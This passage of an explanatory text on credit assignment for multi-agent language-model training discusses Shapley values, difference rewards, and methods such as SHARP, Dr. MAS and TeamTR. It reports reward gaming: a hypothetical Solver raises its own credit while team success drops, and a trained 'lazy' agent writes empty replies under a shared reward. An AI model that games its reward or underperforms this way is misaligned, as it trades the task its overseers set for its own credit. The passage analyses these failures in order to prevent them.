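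The gain is likely to be small, because GRPO already subtracts the average score for each problem. If the Solver's solo score is the same for every attempt at a problem, this subtraction cancels it. If the Solver answers afresh each time, random variation in its score adds noise to the Thinker's credit. The method also reshapes the credit before using it, which may explain why it helps at all.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, considers every possible subteam. Agent i receives

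$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all n agents and v(S) is what subteam S would achieve. This is the average amount that agent i adds if the agents join the team in a random order. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, agents with equal contributions get equal credit, irrelevant agents get none, and the credits add up to the total.

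Suppose a Solver has a success rate of 0.5 alone and 0.8 with a Planner, which never succeeds alone. The Planner adds 0 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The Solver's is 0.65.

However, a fair division isn't necessarily a good training reward. If the Solver switched to a style that succeeds 80% of the time alone but only 70% with the Planner, its Shapley value would rise from 0.65 to 0.75 while the team's success rate fell from 80% to 70%. Difference rewards avoid this problem because they compare results only for the full team.

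The exact value also takes a lot of computation, since ten agents form 1,024 possible subteams. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), therefore approximates it by removing one worker at a time, so each worker's credit is a difference reward. The planner gets a share of its workers' positive credits. On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, an earlier method that gives every agent the same reward. But SHARP's reward also includes a bonus for valid use of tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual credit.

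C3 is the best evidence that individual credit can beat a common reward, but its training results cover only two agents and maths problems.

### Failures that keep coming back

Language-model teams can also end up with a "lazy" agent, as Sunehag and colleagues' maze players did. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a method that trains one agent to direct the reasoning and another to carry it out. After training, the second agent contributed much less than the first and often wrote nothing. Instructions not to give trivial replies helped only partly.

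A shared reward gives an agent little reason to improve if its partner can solve the problem alone, because a blank reply then earns the same reward as a useful one. Better credit assignment may not help either, because an agent that can't improve the result deserves no credit. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of their trained teams, accuracy fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. For some tasks, it may be better to use one agent.

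Group averages cause a different failure when agents take part in different numbers of attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that using one average for everybody multiplies the typical squared size of agent k's update by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and μ_k and σ_k are the corresponding values for the steps in which agent k acts. Suppose nine out of ten attempts succeed, and a search agent acts once in each of two attempts, one of which fails. The factor is then (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6, so this agent's updates are much larger than intended.

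They fix this by comparing each agent's scores with that agent's own average. This raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on maths and 15.2 points on search tasks, and largely removed the sudden jumps in training. It would make no difference in the two-agent coding team, where both agents take part equally in every attempt.

Non-stationarity also returns, even when agents take turns learning. *TeamTR* (2026) considers a team that collects one batch of experience and then updates its agents one after another. By the time the last agent learns, the batch is out of date. The paper's bound on the possible loss grows with the square of the team's size, so it is 25 times larger for ten agents than for two. TeamTR collects new experience after every agent's update and limits the size of each update, which improved stability and accuracy.

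Two learners can also make each other worse. In *JoMoHa* (2026), an Engineer model writes the harness (the instructions and scaffolding) that a Solver model uses. A bad harness makes the Solver fail and gives it poor experience to learn from. A weaker Solver then makes the next harness less effective. *JoMoHa* tries to prevent this by using the outcome of each attempt to coordinate both models' value estimates, and by updating the models on different schedules.
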